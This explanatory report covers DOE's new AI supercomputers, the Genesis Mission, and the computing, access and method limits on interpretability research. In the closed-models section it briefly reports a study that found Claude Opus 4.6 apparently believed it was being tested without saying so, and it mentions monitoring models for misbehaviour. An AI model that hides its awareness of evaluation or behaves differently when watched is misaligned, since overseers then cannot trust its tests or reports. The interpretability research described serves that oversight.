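# The US Department of Energy's New AI Supercomputers, the Genesis Mission and Interpretability Research

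## DOE supercomputers and what interpretability research needs from a computer

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs several of the fastest computers in the world. It built them mainly to simulate things that are hard to observe or experiment on, such as exploding stars and nuclear reactors. In 2025 the department announced new machines for artificial intelligence (AI), with chip and cloud companies paying part of the cost. That November, an executive order made DOE's computers the base of the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI.

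Interpretability researchers might use the DOE's supercomputers. They try to explain why an AI model behaves as it does by reading and changing the computations inside it. They need a computer that can run the model, and more control over it than someone who only wants the model's answers. Speed alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a DOE machine would suit them.

### The centres and their purpose

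DOE's Office of Science supports three supercomputing centres for open research. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) is outside Chicago, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) is in Tennessee, and the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) is at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Universities, companies and national laboratories can apply for computing time there, according to the Office of Science's *Accessing ASCR Facilities*. DOE's fastest machine, El Capitan, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and belongs to the department's nuclear security arm rather than to the Office of Science.

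Argonne and Oak Ridge award most of their computing hours by competition. In a DOE presentation, Brown (2021) said these two centres emphasise applications that use a machine's full capability, which can mean thousands of servers working on one problem. NERSC, which dates back to 1974, does the steadier production work of the Office of Science's own research programmes.

A simulation typically divides its subject into small cells and repeatedly computes how each cell changes over a tiny step of time. Rounding errors can build up over these steps, so programmers traditionally use 64-bit numbers (FP64), which carry about 16 significant digits. The TOP500 list, the standard ranking of supercomputers, also measures speed in FP64, by having each machine solve a very large set of linear equations. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June lists Frontier, at Oak Ridge, in third place with 1.353 exaflops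 (billion billion operations a second) and Aurora, at Argonne, in fourth with 1.012. They kept both places in November, according to a Russian trade report, Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

But AI was part of the plan for both machines. OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* lists modelling, simulation and AI among Frontier's design purposes. When Argonne opened Aurora to researchers in January 2025, the first projects included models of the human circulatory system, nuclear reactors and supernovae. Rick Stevens, who heads computing at the laboratory, also called training large language models for science "a big target", as quoted in insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*.

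### GPUs, memory, number formats and software

These machines get most of their speed from GPUs, processors that do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which suits physics and neural networks. Each GPU has its own fast memory, and a program runs well only if the data it needs at that moment fits there.

A node is one server in a supercomputer. It has one or two ordinary processors, usually several GPUs, and a network connection to the other nodes. The four main machines that preceded the new ones at the three centres had the following GPU nodes, according to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, ALCF's *Aurora Machine Overview*, ALCF's *Polaris Machine Overview* and NERSC's *Perlmutter Architecture*.

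| Machine | Centre | GPU maker | GPU nodes | GPUs per node | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | AMD | 9,856 | 8 | 64 GB |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel | 10,624 | 6 | 128 GB |
| Polaris | Argonne | NVIDIA | 560 | 4 | 40 GB |
| Perlmutter | NERSC | NVIDIA | 1,792 | 4 | 40 GB (80 GB on 256 nodes) |

AMD puts Frontier's GPUs two to a package, so some documents count four per node where a user's program finds eight.

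Neural networks tolerate much lower numerical precision than simulations do. Researchers commonly run models in 16-bit formats (FP16 and a variant called BF16), and newer hardware also handles 8-bit and 4-bit numbers (FP8 and FP4). Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory, and the GPU processes them faster. According to ALCF, the A100, the NVIDIA GPU in Polaris and Perlmutter, performs at most 19.5 trillion operations a second in FP64 and 312 trillion in FP16.

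An exaflop figure therefore means little without its number format. OLCF lists Lux, one of the new machines at Oak Ridge, at 40 exaflops in FP4 and about 0.3 in FP64. The older machines also run faster at lower precision. Aurora reaches 11.6 exaflops and Frontier 11.4 on a version of the TOP500 test that allows lower precision for part of the work.

A GPU also needs software that turns a program into instructions for that chip. NVIDIA's platform is CUDA, and programmers write most AI research software for it first. AMD's is ROCm, which includes a programming language called HIP. HIP is so similar to CUDA that OLCF expects CUDA programmers to have almost nothing new to learn. Intel's platform is oneAPI.

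Most interpretability researchers never write any of these directly. They write Python and use PyTorch, an open-source library that passes the arithmetic to the underlying platform. The differences matter when some of the code bypasses PyTorch for speed. For example, NVIDIA's GPUs schedule threads in groups of 32 and Frontier's in groups of 64, so code hand-tuned for one may need rework on the other.

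### One experiment, step by step

A researcher may want to know how a language model represents a topic such as cooking, and whether that representation affects what the model writes. A common method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits the model's internal numbers into features that people may be able to name.

The researcher starts by loading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters outsiders can download. In a 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB and fits on a single GPU of any of the four machines. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB, which nearly fills the four GPUs of a Polaris node. The same model needs three GPUs on Frontier, two on Aurora, and only one of Lux's 288 GB GPUs.

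Splitting a model across GPUs is routine, but it slows the movement of data, because a Frontier GPU reads its own memory at up to 1,600 GB a second and exchanges data with its neighbours at only 50 to 200 GB a second. Splitting can also scatter one layer's numbers over several GPUs, so the researcher's code has to gather them.

The researcher then runs text through the model, perhaps a billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single A100 at its full 16-bit speed would take about 14 hours. Real programs run well below full speed, but the work is easy to divide because each GPU can have its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. The researcher can also stop each pass at the layer under study, which halves the computation for a middle layer.

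While the model processes the text, the researcher records its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers for every token to the next layer. In PyTorch, a researcher can attach a short function called a hook, which runs whenever a layer finishes and can copy that layer's output. In a model of this size, each token's list might have 4,096 entries, which take up 8 KB. A billion tokens then produce about 8 TB for one layer and, if the model has 32 layers, more than 260 TB for all of them.

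A work area on Frontier's main file system has a quota of 50 TB, and OLCF deletes files there after 90 days. The quota is enough for the activations from one layer but not from the whole model. The researcher can instead train the autoencoder on activations as the model produces them and then discard them, but this requires running the model again for every new attempt.

The autoencoder itself is simple. It takes the activations *x* for one token, computes a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

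*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ₐ*f* + *b*ₐ

*W*ₑ and *W*ₐ are the encoding and decoding matrices, *b*ₑ and *b*ₐ are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this quantity small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The researcher also has to keep the decoding directions at a fixed length, because otherwise the network can reduce the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging *W*ₐ, without making the features sparser. Researchers hope that each token will have only a handful of active features, and that a person looking at the texts where a feature is active can tell what they have in common.

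With 65,536 features, the two matrices together have about 537 million parameters. Training them with a standard method in 32-bit storage takes roughly 9 GB of memory, so the autoencoder and the 8-billion-parameter model can fit together on one 40 GB GPU. Training on a billion tokens requires about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take an A100 just under three hours at peak 16-bit speed or about 46 hours at peak FP64 speed.

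OLCF recommends BF16 over FP16 for 16-bit machine learning on Frontier, because Frontier's GPUs turn very small FP16 values into zero and some models then fail to train.

Now the researcher looks through the features and finds one that is strongest on recipes. So far that is only a correlation. To test it, the researcher attaches another hook, which changes the activations while the model is running:

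*x*′ = *x* + (*a* − *fⱼ*)*dⱼ*

Here *fⱼ* is the feature's current strength, *a* is the strength the researcher wants, and *dⱼ* is the feature's direction, one column of *W*ₐ. Setting *a* to zero switches the feature off, and a large *a* turns it up. The later layers then run on *x*′. If the model now brings up oven temperatures when answering a question about tax law, the feature evidently affects what it writes. If the answer doesn't change, the name "cooking" may describe little more than the texts the researcher looked at.

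This step requires altering the model while it runs, which a chat product does not allow. Inference services, which run models for many users, usually do not allow it either. Argonne National Laboratory has one that gives researchers cloud-like access to language models, according to its *Next-Generation AI Systems*, but services of this type normally return text and provide no way to attach a hook. The researcher therefore needs to run the model in their own program.

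The step needs very little computing, though. To produce one token, the GPU has to read every parameter once. An A100 with 40 GB of memory reads 1,555 GB a second, so reading 16 GB of parameters takes about a hundredth of a second, and an answer of 200 tokens takes around two seconds. The researcher then tries another strength, feature or question, perhaps a hundred times in an afternoon.

Supercomputers traditionally run jobs from a queue instead. A user connects to a login node, a shared computer for editing files and preparing work, and submits a script that specifies how many nodes the job needs and for how long. A scheduler starts the job when the nodes are free. OLCF tells users never to launch parallel jobs on Frontier's login nodes, and Polaris's login nodes have no GPUs. If each of the hundred tries waited an hour in the queue, the waiting alone would take just over four days.

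Several options reduce this problem. Polaris has separate queues for debugging, according to AMReX-Astro's *Working at ALCF*, a set of notes by astrophysics programmers. ALCF also runs JupyterHub, a service for interactive notebooks, and a user can request an interactive session to type commands on a node directly. But the user still has to wait for the node, which then sits idle while they think about the last result.

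The whole experiment is small by the standards of these centres. Even at a third of full speed, running the text through half the model and training one autoencoder would take about 30 GPU-hours, or less than eight hours on one of Polaris's 560 nodes. Most of the computing demand comes from repetition. Training ten versions of the autoencoder for each of 32 layers would take about 700 node-hours (a node-hour is one node used for one hour), not counting the time to run the text through the model, and larger models need more computing at every step. That is very little for a centre where a single job can fill thousands of nodes, though it is a lot for a university group with one server.

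### What "AI-ready" has to mean

A machine can have enormous FP8 speed and still be useless for this experiment, because the library with the hooks crashes, or the queue is too slow, or the researcher cannot get an account. For interpretability, then, an "AI-ready" computer has to meet conditions of four kinds:

- Hardware: one node, or a few well-connected ones, can hold the model with room left for activations and an autoencoder. The GPUs are fast in 16-bit formats, and there is storage for tens of terabytes that lasts as long as the project.
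- Software: PyTorch and the interpretability libraries built on it run correctly on the machine's GPUs, at a reasonable speed, without the researcher having to rewrite them.
- Way of working: a researcher can get a few GPUs within minutes and keep a model loaded through an afternoon of small changes, as well as submit long training jobs overnight.
- Access: people outside DOE can get hours for studying AI models themselves, and not only for using AI in physics or chemistry. The rules let them bring in the model they want to study, change its internals and publish what they find.

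## What limits interpretability research outside the large AI companies

The autoencoder experiment described earlier needs about 30 GPU-hours, which many university groups could get. But some researchers outside the large AI companies report that a lack of resources holds back their work. Five obstacles might be responsible, and buying computers helps with only some of them: too few GPUs, tools that fail on very large models, no access to the internals of closed models, a shortage of skilled people, and methods that do not yet work well enough.

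### How many GPUs researchers have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 about the computing they could use for one project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Most (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% had a cluster that could not run one job across several nodes. Two thirds rated their cluster at three out of five or lower. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs.

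The survey sampled only 50 people, mostly PhD students, at 35 institutions. They heard of it by word of mouth, on Twitter or in academic Slack channels, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. But better evidence is scarce, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still took its figures on academic GPUs from a 2024 survey with the same results.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same number, a median of four GPUs, from much more data. It covers 5,889 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as language models) that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Only about one paper in six stated a number of GPUs, so the researchers also surveyed 229 first authors. They could compare the published and self-reported figures for 140 papers, and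 in 46% of these the self-reported figure was higher, perhaps because it included experiments that the final version left out.

These figures describe projects that people finished. They can't show how many projects researchers dropped or made smaller because they had only four GPUs.

Interpretability papers vary in how much computing power they need. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, needed relatively little. It ran all its experiments on one node with four RTX 3090s, desktop GPUs with 24 GB of memory that cost about $1,300 each in 2024. One set of experiments took about a day, and preliminary work took another week. Its work on real language models used models and autoencoders that other people had already trained.

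*SAGE* (2025), which uses an AI agent to explain autoencoder features, attributes its limitations mainly to resource constraints. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) also calls cost a barrier, particularly in academic settings. Part of that cost is separate from researchers' own GPUs, because many groups pay for a company's model to write and grade descriptions of features. Free supercomputer time would save that money only if an open-weight model could do the job about as well.

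Researchers need far more computing power if they train the language model themselves, which lets them control its design and what it learns from. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short test runs that four A100 GPUs would take 18 days to train a model with 1 billion parameters and 170 days to train one with 6.9 billion. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained models with only five layers on a dataset of very simple stories, as a testbed for interpretability methods. Its limitations section says that such a small model restricts the range of features researchers can recover and leaves a larger one to future work, but does not give a lack of GPUs as the reason.

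### Rented GPUs and public grants

A group with money can rent the GPUs it lacks. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists median on-demand prices for November 2026 of $1.94 an hour for an A100, $3.92 for an H100, $4.61 for an H200 and $7.99 for a B200, one of NVIDIA's newer GPUs. At the A100 price, the 30-hour experiment costs about $58. Training ten autoencoders for each of a model's 32 layers takes about 2,800 GPU-hours, which costs about $5,400 at the same price.

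Keeping a very large model loaded is much more expensive. A server with eight H200s costs about $37 an hour at the median price, or $323,000 a year.

Researchers may be unable to rent a GPU at the median price, or at all. H200 listings ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, and Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen by 40% as demand for AI services surged in 2026. For groups that use GPUs constantly, buying is cheaper than renting. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

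The main public alternative in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers access to computers, data and models from public centres and companies. NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists advancing AI interpretability among NAIRR's stated goals, so a researcher should not have to present a study of a language model as physics or chemistry.

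The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but NSF is turning it into a permanent programme. In September 2026 it announced $35 million over five years for an operations centre at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will run a national portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that provide the computers, so the award will not buy $35 million worth of GPUs.

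The pilot's computing depends heavily on partners' contributions. NSF announced that one company, Voltage Park, had promised a million H100 hours, equal to 114 GPUs running for a year. If 800 projects shared those hours equally, each would get 1,250. That is plenty for an autoencoder study on a small model, but it would run an eight-GPU server for less than a week.

Applications also take time. According to a 2024 version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if a request was submitted by the 15th of a month, reviewers typically decided on it by the end of the following month. Someone who applied on the 16th could wait more than ten weeks.

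### Models too large for one server

Researchers with enough GPUs could still struggle with a large model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model each studied. Among papers since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available by then.

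The survey doesn't explain why researchers chose the models they did. Small models cost less to run, and results on a familiar model are easier to compare. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering difficulty is also part of the reason. They judge that a laboratory with high-end GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but that larger models are much harder to work with. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory in a 16-bit format. With the GPUs of the time, researchers had to spread it over several nodes and then make their experiment work with code that splits every layer between machines.

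Their remedy combines NNsight, a Python library that extends PyTorch, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded for many users at once. A researcher writes ordinary-looking code that names a place in the model and a change to make there. NNsight first records the steps as an "intervention graph", a list of which internal values to read, what to compute from them and where to put the results. It then sends the graph to NDIF, which carries out the steps while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

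In one example, the code sets three neurons in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a high value, which makes the model output "lie" instead of "truth". The same few lines can run on a laptop with a small model or on NDIF with a very large one. NDIF's software handles any splitting of the model between GPUs.

This also suits interpretability researchers, who might make a hundred small changes in an afternoon. On an ordinary supercomputer, each user has to request whole machines and load a model onto them. On NDIF, a task may last a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and the next person can use the same copy of the model straight afterwards. Researchers therefore don't have to queue for nodes each time they make a change.

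NDIF is free for researchers and educators who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Its main limit is the amount of hardware. It runs on one node with eight H200 GPUs and six older nodes with four A40s each, all part of the Delta supercomputer in Illinois. The H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model shown on NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, needs 810 GB in 16-bit format, so only one model of that size fits. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 GB in that format and would fit only if stored with fewer bits per parameter.

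### Closed models

NDIF can't help with a model whose parameters its developer keeps secret, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

This keeps outsiders from studying some of the questions that matter most for safety. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers worked at Anthropic and had the model's activations. An outside group without them could not have repeated the study on that model, even with ten times as many GPUs.

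Outsiders can try the same method on open-weight models, and Anthropic published training code and trained versions for several of them. It is uncertain whether the results carry over to companies' own models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post that discusses recent work on neurons, says outsiders have "no idea" if such techniques apply to company models with non-public designs, but that it is reasonable to expect some of the work to transfer.

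Bau Lab, the research group behind NDIF, proposes a compromise in *NDIF resilient ecosystem*. Researchers would send their experiments to a model through NNsight without having a copy of the model. In principle, a company could offer this for its own closed models. Even with enough computers, it would need a reason to do so and would have to trust that the returned activations did not reveal too much about the model.

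### Unsolved problems of method

Even researchers with a lot of computing power report other obstacles. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the branch of the field that tries to work out the mechanisms inside a model. It lists cost as a problem, because sparse autoencoders are expensive to train on large models, but it also criticises the theory behind these autoencoders and the size of their errors.

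Researchers can test how much an autoencoder's copy of the activations has lost by feeding the copy to the model's later layers in place of the original and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. When OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The features left part of the activations unexplained, even though OpenAI had plenty of GPUs.

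Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey, who both co-wrote the review, have since described changes of direction at their companies. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks specific safety problems and measures whether its methods help solve them.

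A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. Doing this completely has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitoring, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

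Besides difficulty, Lindsey gave two other reasons for the change: newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, and Anthropic needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened. A team might set aside even a promising long-term project for such reasons. Neither company's team gave a lack of GPUs as the reason it changed course.

Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argued that the field made a mistake when it began relying on autoencoders. Researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata thinks that most neurons have one understandable job and that researchers can study them directly. In a preliminary audit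 of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job (counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately), about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) later provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that neurons are mostly inactive, that short descriptions can capture what neurons do, and that researchers can predict when they will fire.

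Others doubt how much this achieves. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since someone could label most neurons without knowing how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

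The dispute affects how much computing the field needs. If Cammarata is right, researchers can skip the autoencoders and spend their GPU time running models and testing explanations of neurons. Anthropic's method of translating activations into text would instead increase the need for computing, because it trains two copies of the language model, one to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training every parameter of both copies by a standard method would take about 256 GB of memory. That is roughly 30 times as much as the sparse autoencoder in the earlier experiment needed, and more than the 96 GB available on four RTX 3090s.

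### The number of skilled people

Few people work on interpretability. Shallow Review (2025), a directory of AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated 100 to 200 for attempts to work out a model's mechanisms. Both estimates include company employees, so the number outside the large companies is lower.

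The field's small size does not prove a shortage of skilled people, because it could also result from too few paid positions, which money would fix. There is somewhat better evidence for a shortage of engineering work. Hao and colleagues classed only 1.5% of their foundation-model papers as toolkit or infrastructure papers, and scientists need this kind of software to study very large models. NDIF reduces each group's need for engineers by having one team do the work for everyone.

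### Which obstacles matter most

Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have large computers, skilled colleagues and full access to their companies' models, but they have not produced a complete account of how a leading model works. By this comparison, unsolved problems of method are a bigger obstacle than shortages of computing power, skilled staff or model access.

The second limit is access to closed models. It matters less for basic research, which can use open-weight models, but anyone who wants to check the internals of a particular commercial model needs that access.

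The difficulty of running very large open models ranks third, ahead of the general shortage of GPUs. A group with four GPUs can do useful work on small models and can rent a few more for thousands of dollars, but it cannot keep a model with hundreds of billions of parameters loaded and may not have the software to experiment on it. The shortage of people ranks last only because the evidence for it is so weak.

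Which limit matters most depends on the project. For a student who wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, it is by far the shortage of GPUs. More computing power may also improve research methods by letting researchers test more ideas and repeat each other's experiments on larger models, but nobody can predict how much it would help.

### Proposals for public funding

The US government has endorsed both interpretability research and wider access to computing. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, argued that poor understanding of how AI systems work makes it hard to use them in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA together with NSF and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre. It separately recommended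 expanding researchers' access to private-sector computing and models through NAIRR, and building a permanent operation to run NAIRR. The plan did not reserve any computing for interpretability.

Hao and colleagues recommend shared, affordable computing so that more people can take part in AI research. Khandelwal and colleagues give a reason why this could make the science better as well as fairer. When OpenAI released the image model CLIP in 2021, many people credited its success to its training method. Three years later, controlled experiments showed that they had given the method too much credit. Smaller groups might have found this out sooner if they could have afforded the experiments.

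Some evidence counts against the idea that more GPUs will automatically lead to progress. Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and a paper's citations, although total computing speed had a stronger one. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, reached the conclusion in its title. Citations, however, are a poor measure of whether a model becomes safer or better understood. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* asks whether national infrastructure will also serve computing research outside AI, and whether researchers at poorer institutions will know how to use it.

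Grants of GPU-hours suit groups that want to train their own models or autoencoders. For experiments on the largest open models, a shared service such as NDIF can support more groups with the same hardware, because they all use one loaded copy of the model. At Sarı's median price, renting another eight-H200 server for a year would cost less than 5% of the NAIRR operations centre's average annual award, excluding staff and storage.

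## The machines announced in 2025 and what is running by December 2026

Between May and October 2025, DOE announced eight new machines for its three open-research centres. The largest is supposed to have 100,000 GPUs, while NDIF serves all its users from 32. By early December 2026, only Lux, at Oak Ridge, was publicly known to be running. Berkeley Lab had also received a test system for Doudna, another of the eight.

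### Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge

DOE announced Lux and Discovery on 27 October 2025. AMD makes the GPUs for both, and *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) describes them as parts of a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department. Lux is a partnership in which AMD pays part of the cost, while DOE bought Discovery through a competitive procurement.

Lux has more than 4,000 MI355X GPUs in more than 500 nodes, with eight in each node. Each GPU has 288 GB of memory and reads it at 8 TB a second, five times as fast as a Frontier GPU. In the earlier experiment, an A100 took about two seconds to generate a 200-token answer. At 8 TB a second, the same answer would take about 0.4 seconds.

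Each node also has its own fast solid-state drives, which hold over 24 TB according to OLCF. The activations of one layer for a billion tokens took up about 8 TB in the earlier example, so a single node could hold three layers' worth while a job runs.

Lux schedules work with Slurm, the usual queue for supercomputer jobs, and Kubernetes, which comes from the cloud industry and can keep a program running indefinitely, restarting it if it fails. OLCF plans to adjust the number of nodes under each according to demand, and expects to set some aside for persistent services. In principle, one of those services could be a language model that stays loaded while researchers experiment on it, as on NDIF, if OLCF lets its users run one.

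Lux was due in early 2026. It first appeared on the TOP500 list on 16 November, in 14th place, at 220.79 petaflops. Four days later, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live. The delay may be shorter than these dates suggest, because TOP500 publishes its list only in June and November, and Lux could have started work in the summer. But if it had been fully working in early 2026, it could have made the June list.

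Discovery is due in 2028. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *The next evolution in leadership-class artificial intelligence supercomputing systems*, the server maker HPE will build it with AMD's MI430X GPUs and a new generation of AMD CPUs. AMD specifies 432 GB of memory for the MI430X. Oak Ridge promised "significantly greater performance than Frontier" in every part of the system, but did not give the number of GPUs or the speed. It expects scientists to use Discovery for simulation combined with AI, which makes Discovery much closer to a successor to Frontier than Lux is.

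### Equinox, Solstice and three other systems at Argonne

A day after the Oak Ridge announcement, DOE, Argonne, NVIDIA and the cloud company Oracle announced two much larger machines. Equinox would have 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000, which would make Solstice the department's largest AI supercomputer, according to NVIDIA (2025). The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* gives their purpose as training and running new "frontier models and reasoning models" for open science. Oracle also promised DOE immediate access to other NVIDIA GPUs.

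The partners gave dates only for Equinox. DOE promised in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* that construction would begin immediately and delivery would follow in 2026. NVIDIA expected the machine in the first half of that year, according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on U.S. Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*.

Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on large machines, initially wrote that he could not tell who was paying for Solstice or where it would be located. Argonne has since confirmed that both Solstice and Equinox will be on its campus, with Equinox in the existing ALCF building.

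Accounts of their progress in 2026 conflict. In May, Ian Buck, who runs NVIDIA's supercomputing business, discussed the machines at a technology conference in Washington. NVIDIA's report of the event, *Powering the Next American Century*, describes Equinox as "being stood up now". In late June, Argonne National Laboratory still described both machines on its website as "in the planning stages".

Perhaps NVIDIA was counting the assembly of equipment somewhere other than Argonne, or the laboratory had not updated its website. Either way, Equinox was not open to users in the first half of the year, when NVIDIA had expected it to be available. In November, Amir called Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, which suggests that Equinox was not yet running, but the phrase may come from publicity material and is weak evidence. Neither Argonne nor NVIDIA appears to have announced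 an opening since.

The chip planned for Solstice has changed. Buck said in May that the machine's 100,000 GPUs would come from NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, which pairs the Rubin GPU, Blackwell's successor, with an ordinary processor called Vera. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, according to NVIDIA's specifications. The change makes the planned machine much faster, but the chip originally announced was already on sale, and Solstice still has no public completion date.

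Argonne announced three further NVIDIA systems at the same time. Minerva, which it is building with World Wide Technology, is for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Tara is also for inference, and Argonne wants to link it closely to its simulation machines. Janus, built with HPE, is for training people in AI and supercomputing. Argonne gave no GPU counts or dates for any of them. In late June 2026, it listed only Aurora, Polaris and its inference service as current systems supporting the Genesis Mission.

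The inference systems will be of little use to interpretability researchers if Argonne offers them only as a service that returns text.

### Doudna at Berkeley

In May 2025, DOE announced Doudna, NERSC's next main machine, which Dell is building with the Vera Rubin platform. It was due in 2026, mainly for molecular dynamics, high-energy physics, and training and running AI models, according to Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025). NERSC's announcement of the same title said Doudna should have more than ten times the performance of Perlmutter, NERSC's current machine. NERSC did not say how many GPUs that would take.

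Researchers began preparing well before the hardware arrived. NVIDIA's *The Supercomputer Designed to Accelerate Nobel-Worthy Science* reports that over 20 teams are moving their work to Doudna, on subjects from climate models to particle physics. Some of these teams use PyTorch.

SiliconANGLE's *AI and supercomputing converge as NERSC prepares its Doudna system* (2025) reported that in November 2025 NERSC was still preparing to deploy Doudna in 2026. Berkeley Lab later announced the delivery of Cech, an early-access system with Blackwell GPUs. Early-access systems let staff and selected users find problems in their programs before the main machine arrives. Cech's chips are a generation older than Doudna's, but they run the same NVIDIA software platform. As of 5 December 2026, Berkeley Lab did not appear to have announced the delivery of Doudna itself.

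Los Alamos National Laboratory is also getting two machines, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build on the Vera Rubin platform for DOE's nuclear security agency, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

### Promises and deliveries

| Machine | Centre | Companies | GPUs | Memory per GPU | Promised for | State in early December 2026 |
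|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Over 4,000 MI355X | 288 GB | Early 2026 | Running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | MI430X, number not given | 432 GB | 2028 | Planned |
| Equinox | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | 10,000 Blackwell | Not given | First half of 2026 | No opening announced |
| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | 100,000, first Blackwell, now Rubin | 288 GB (Rubin) | No date | Planned |
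| Tara | Argonne | NVIDIA | Not given | Not given | No date | No opening announced |
| Minerva | Argonne | NVIDIA, World Wide Technology | Not given | Not given | No date | No opening announced |
| Janus | Argonne | NVIDIA, HPE | Not given | Not given | No date | No opening announced |
| Doudna | NERSC | Dell, NVIDIA | Rubin, number not given | 288 GB | 2026 | No delivery announced |
| Cech (test system for Doudna) | NERSC | NVIDIA | Blackwell, number not given | Not given | No date | Delivered |

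Lux, Equinox and Solstice are the only machines here with published GPU counts, which total about 114,000. Lux has 3.5% of them. A researcher who applies for time on a new DOE machine today is applying for AMD hardware, although most of the GPUs DOE has announced are NVIDIA's.

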